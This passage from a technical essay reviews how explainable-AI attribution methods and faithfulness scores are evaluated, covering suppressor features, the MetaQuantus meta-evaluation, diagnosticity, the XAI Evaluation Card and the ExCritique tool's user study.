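Lee and colleagues concede that results on handmade networks may not carry over to real ones. In their own tests, some errors were larger on trained networks than on handmade ones, and others were smaller. A handmade network can therefore exaggerate a method's weakness. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handmade cancelling network but 0.060 on the trained ones, perhaps because a trained network spreads the behaviour over many neurons, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

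The known answer is also less certain for a trained network, which may not have learned the intended behaviour. The trained cancelling networks had a mean squared error of 0.160 in their predictions, so some of the apparent attribution error may come from the network. The same problem arises with pictures of shapes on textured backgrounds. Attribution methods placed about 95% of the importance on the shape for one type of network and about 70% for another. The second type may have used the background more, or the methods may have explained it less well, and this test can't show which.

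The researchers trained two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and one version did so more reliably. On the reliable version, removing one word at a time placed all the importance on the trigger word (a score of 1.000), while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. On the other version, the scores were 0.078 and −0.006. All five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but the best score fell by more than 90% between these slightly different models. A developer could carry over the ranking from this test with some confidence, but not the scores.

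If an explanation method gives importance to a feature with no influence, in a model simple enough to check by hand, the method needs repair before anyone relies on it. Passing this test shows only that the method can handle that case.

### An important feature that predicts nothing

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle which explanation is correct. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model must use age to recognise an abnormal reading.

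Suppose, using invented numbers, that the normal reading is 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70, and that the model outputs the excess over normal. If two patients aged 30 and 70 both have a reading of 135, the model outputs 20 for the younger and 0 for the older. If an evaluator replaces both ages with an average age, whose normal reading is 125, the model outputs 10 for both patients, and its output no longer separates the sick patient from the healthy one. A removal test would therefore rank age as important, although age alone doesn't predict who has the disease.

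In its simplest form, the example has two features, X₁ and X₂, and a quantity Y that the model should predict:

X₁ = Y − X₂, with X₂ independent of Y

The best linear model outputs X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. It gives X₂ a weight of 1 only to cancel the noise that X₂ adds to X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley values, counterfactual explanations and several other popular methods assign importance to suppressors, and that faithfulness scores based on removing features are higher when methods do this.

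They propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if

importance of Xⱼ ≠ 0 implies that Xⱼ and Y are statistically associated

By this standard, the right importance for X₂ is zero. But in the simplest XAI-Units test, which uses a weighted sum, the expected importance of each feature is its weight times its value. For the same model, this would make the importance of X₂ equal to its value. Both papers derive the right answer from a fully known model, but their answers conflict because they address different questions.

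Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with what a user needs to know. A developer who wants to delete unused columns from a database has to keep age because the model uses it, so an explanation that marks age as important is right for that purpose. The same explanation would mislead a medical researcher looking for factors linked to the disease. A regulator who finds that a hiring model uses applicants' sex needs to know whether the model exploits a difference between men and women or corrects for one, which an importance value alone doesn't show.

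The example is a weaker objection to faithfulness scores than it seems. Changing only the age in the patient's record does change the model's output, so a faithfulness score that reflects this is correct about the model. The example shows only that we can't infer that a feature is linked to the disease from the fact that the model needs it. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this when they say that faithfulness is insufficient for such purposes, but they also list it among the ways evaluation neglects correctness.

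Requiring the association property can also exclude useful answers. Suppose a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone predicts whether the lamp is on, so a method with the association property must give both an importance of zero, even though together they determine the lamp's state. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this general objection to remedies that relate each feature to the target separately, because interactions between features can create information that no single feature contains.

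Formal definitions may also show that the data can't answer a question. Telling a rejected applicant which real-world change would reverse a decision requires causal knowledge, and Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that this knowledge must generally be complete. *Feature salience* (2026) likewise argues that common goals of explanation depend on causal knowledge that attribution methods can't provide.

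*Position* (2026) supports the call for definitions with the example of LIME. Users of LIME must choose how large a neighbourhood of the input to examine, but nobody has said what aspect of the explanation this setting should control. A definition would give evaluators a basis for this choice, but it might still not fit the use. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal check can establish that it does, and recommend seeking agreement among the professions involved, so the evaluator still has to justify the definition.

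### Disturbing a score's inputs

Most networks have no known correct explanation to compare with, but an evaluator can still check whether a score behaves sensibly. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MetaQuantus framework for this. It starts from a comparison of attribution methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, in which the plain gradient ranked first by one faithfulness score and last by another.

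They write a score as

q = Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ)

where Φ is the explanation method, x the input, f the model, ŷ its output and τ the settings of the score Ψ. The evaluator holds the explanation method and the settings fixed, changes the input or the model, and recomputes the score. The framework covers two kinds of change:

- **Minor disturbances** leave the model's output almost the same, |ŷ − y′| ≤ ε for some small ε, where y′ is the output after the change. A good score should hardly move.
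- **Disruptive disturbances** randomise the input or the model, so that the output changes. A good score should change clearly.

The evaluator can check the size of each disturbance from the model's output without knowing the correct explanation. Hedström and colleagues hold that without a known correct explanation, evaluators can study a score's reliability but not its validity.

The hospital stamp shows how an invalid score could pass. Suppose the score measures the overlap between a heat map and the shadow that a doctor marked on the X-ray. If the heat map marks the shadow, a little noise in the picture might lower the score from 0.95 to 0.93, while random weights in the network would scatter the heat map and lower the score to 0.10. The score changes little under small changes and a lot under large ones, but it would still be 0 for a correct explanation that marked the stamp.

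A valid score can also fail a test that requires it to change when the model's weights are randomized. Suppose the model is a weighted sum, and the explanation gives each feature its weight times its value. This explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any set of features, so its infidelity is 0. If the evaluator replaces the weights with random ones and recomputes the explanation, the infidelity is still 0, because the new explanation is just as faithful to the new model. High scores for descriptions of random networks can be correct for the same reason. A faithful explanation can also change after a minor disturbance, because the model can reach the same output in a different way.

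Passing both tests is therefore reassuring but not strictly necessary for a faithfulness score. The score must, however, distinguish a good explanation of a model from a random one for the same model.

### Pairs of explanations with a known order

This ability is the diagnosticity that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. For a score F and two explanations u and v,

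diagnosticity = P( F(u) > F(v), given that u is more faithful than v )

assuming that a higher F is better. In practice, the evaluator takes u from an attribution method, fills v with random values, and counts the share of pairs in which u scores higher. This relies on the assumption that the attribution method is usually more faithful than chance, which is much weaker than assuming that it is correct.

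Chan and colleagues weighed each score's diagnosticity against the number of model runs it required. They preferred comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did at least about as well as scores that required more runs. DFMIT, which required the fewest runs, checks only whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label, and its diagnosticity was below 0.1.

A yes-or-no score can produce a figure that low, below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, without usually rating random explanations higher, because many pairs are tied. If removing the top word changes the label for 8% of the real explanations and 2% of the random ones, independently, the real explanation wins in about 8% of pairs, the random one wins in about 2%, and the rest are tied. Counting each tie as half a win would instead give a diagnosticity of 0.53. The score is still nearly useless for comparing single explanations because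 it can seldom separate them.

High diagnosticity doesn't prove validity either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) noted that comprehensiveness and sufficiency do well on this test but suffer from out-of-distribution inputs. Missing words distort the scores of both explanations in a pair, so the better one can still score higher. A score may also detect random values nearly every time but be no better than chance at separating two good attribution methods, which is the comparison most papers need.

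*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds harder pairs by editing the model, and extends the test to explanations in words. In its example, a model correctly answers "No" to the question "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has learned that she is a singer. If a researcher edits the model to treat her as a lawyer, the answer is still "No", but an explanation that mentions singing is now unfaithful, while one that mentions law is faithful. Both are fluent, so rejecting nonsense isn't enough to rank them correctly, and judging by plausibility would favour the wrong one. However, the correct ranking depends on how fully the edit worked. If the model still connects Rihanna with singing in some contexts, the explanation that mentions singing may be partly faithful.

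Oikarinen and colleagues use the same logic to test scores for neuron descriptions. They damage a good description in a known direction and check that the score falls. All these tests can expose a bad score, but to validate a score for a particular use, the pairs would have to differ in the way that matters for that use.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

A reader can weigh such evidence only if the paper that introduces a score reports it. Gipiškis and Kurasova conclude from eleven earlier surveys that papers often introduce a score without naming the property it is meant to measure or the conditions under which it works. They propose the XAI Evaluation Card, a one-page form to accompany any new score, and fill it in for the deletion score as an example. The table shortens the entries from that example.

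| Field | Entry for the deletion score |
|---|---|
| Name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target property | Faithfulness, in the sense that the model needs the marked features |
| Level of evaluation | Functionally-grounded, without people |
| Context | Attributions for single outputs, in images and text |
| Assumptions | Removing important features lowers the output, and the replacement value doesn't break the model |
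| Implementation | Public code |
| Validation evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value, with a moderate to high computing cost |
| Gaming risk | A method could select features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failures | Correlated features, because the model can fall back on one that remains |
| Related scores | Similar to comprehensiveness, often paired with insertion |
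| Handling disagreement | Prefer deletion to insertion if the use requires finding features the model needs |
| Limitations | May measure robustness to missing data; not for use alone |

The field for gaming risk is the most unusual, because it requires the inventors of a score to describe how someone could get a good result without producing a better explanation. The dog example is one such case, where a method scores well by ranking the grass highly because grey patches confuse the classifier. The field for disagreement is also useful, because it bases the choice between two conflicting scores on a purpose, such as a safety audit, instead of averaging them.

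The worked card also shows how a completed form can mislead. It describes a successful gaming attempt as a "high" deletion score and correlated features as making the score "artificially low". Both words are reversed, because lower is better under the usual definition. The form has no field for whether higher or lower is better and none for the settings, so a complete card could omit the group size and replacement value that the evaluator used. The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers related information for attribution methods, including choices such as the reference input. A study could report both the card and the checklist.

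The form has a more serious gap in validation. It has fields for the score's sensitivity, stability and correlation with related scores, but none of these shows that the score measures the target property. Two scores can agree because they share a replacement value, for example. Adding a line for comparisons with known answers, and another for user studies when the claim is about users, would fix this.

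Gipiškis and Kurasova call the card a minimal standard and admit that it does not resolve "deeper disagreements about what properties XAI explanations should satisfy". The card also can't establish whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. They suggest that conferences add the card to their checklists, starting with workshops. They also suggest that language models draft the factual fields while researchers fill in those that need judgment, such as gaming risk. They haven't tested whether cards change how people report or choose scores. Since the inventors of a score complete its card, reviewers would have to check the entries on gaming and failure with particular care.

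### Looking at scores beside the cases

A card describes a score in general, but an evaluator may also want to know why one explanation got 0.48. The tool *ExCritique* displays thousands of explanations on a map, with the distribution of three scores above it. Users can select a range on each score, open a case, and see the picture, the question, the model's answer, its explanation and the steps behind each score. The explanations come from models that answer questions about pictures, and the scores are

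visual fidelity = claims in the explanation that a second model confirms from the picture / all claims checked

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

concept attribution = relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions / all relevant things found

After the program masks the answers in the explanation, a third model estimates the support for each answer. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

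In one case, the model wrongly described the relationship between a cow and some sheep as symbiotic instead of competitive. The explanation still got a perfect 1.000 for concept attribution because it mentioned both animals. Its contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.995 + 0.915) = 0.479, because it supported "symbiotic" at 0.915 and "competitive" at 0.995. Without these intermediate values, a reader could not tell whether the explanation supported two answers strongly or several answers weakly.

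In another case, a model called a black shirt white. Contrastiveness was 0.001, but the program had masked the colour words, and almost nothing else in the explanation distinguished one answer from another. The low score may therefore reflect the masking, even though it seems correct for a bad explanation. Five of the study's participants noticed cases where masking had removed the evidence in this way. The researchers also point out a weakness of visual fidelity. It was only 0.333 in the cow and sheep case because the explanation relied on common-sense claims that the picture alone could not confirm.

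The user study compared the tool with a spreadsheet-like display of the same information. Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students with experience in machine learning, used each for ten minutes to find problems in the explanations or the scores.

| Measure | *ExCritique* | Spreadsheet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 6.25 | 5.56 | 0.31 |
| Cases with a reported problem | 2.44 | 1.69 | 0.04 |
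| Understanding of explanation quality (median, 1 to 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0.015 |
| Understanding of how the scores perform (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.011 |

The difference in reported problems was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47, so the benefit could be very small. Participants answered five rating questions, and the paper doesn't correct the p-values for the number of tests. With the simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by five, neither of the two ratings in the table is significant. The other three ratings, for efficiency, the transparency of the scores and trust in them, did not differ significantly. The spreadsheet did slightly better on a standard usability questionnaire.

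The researchers counted every problem that participants reported without checking whether it was real, so a tool that made people more suspicious would also have raised the count. Planting errors, as in the test for auditors, would let researchers separate real problems from false alarms. Even then, the study would test only what people can check against the picture. The model wrote its explanation after choosing its answer, and an explanation can describe the picture accurately without describing how the model reached that answer.
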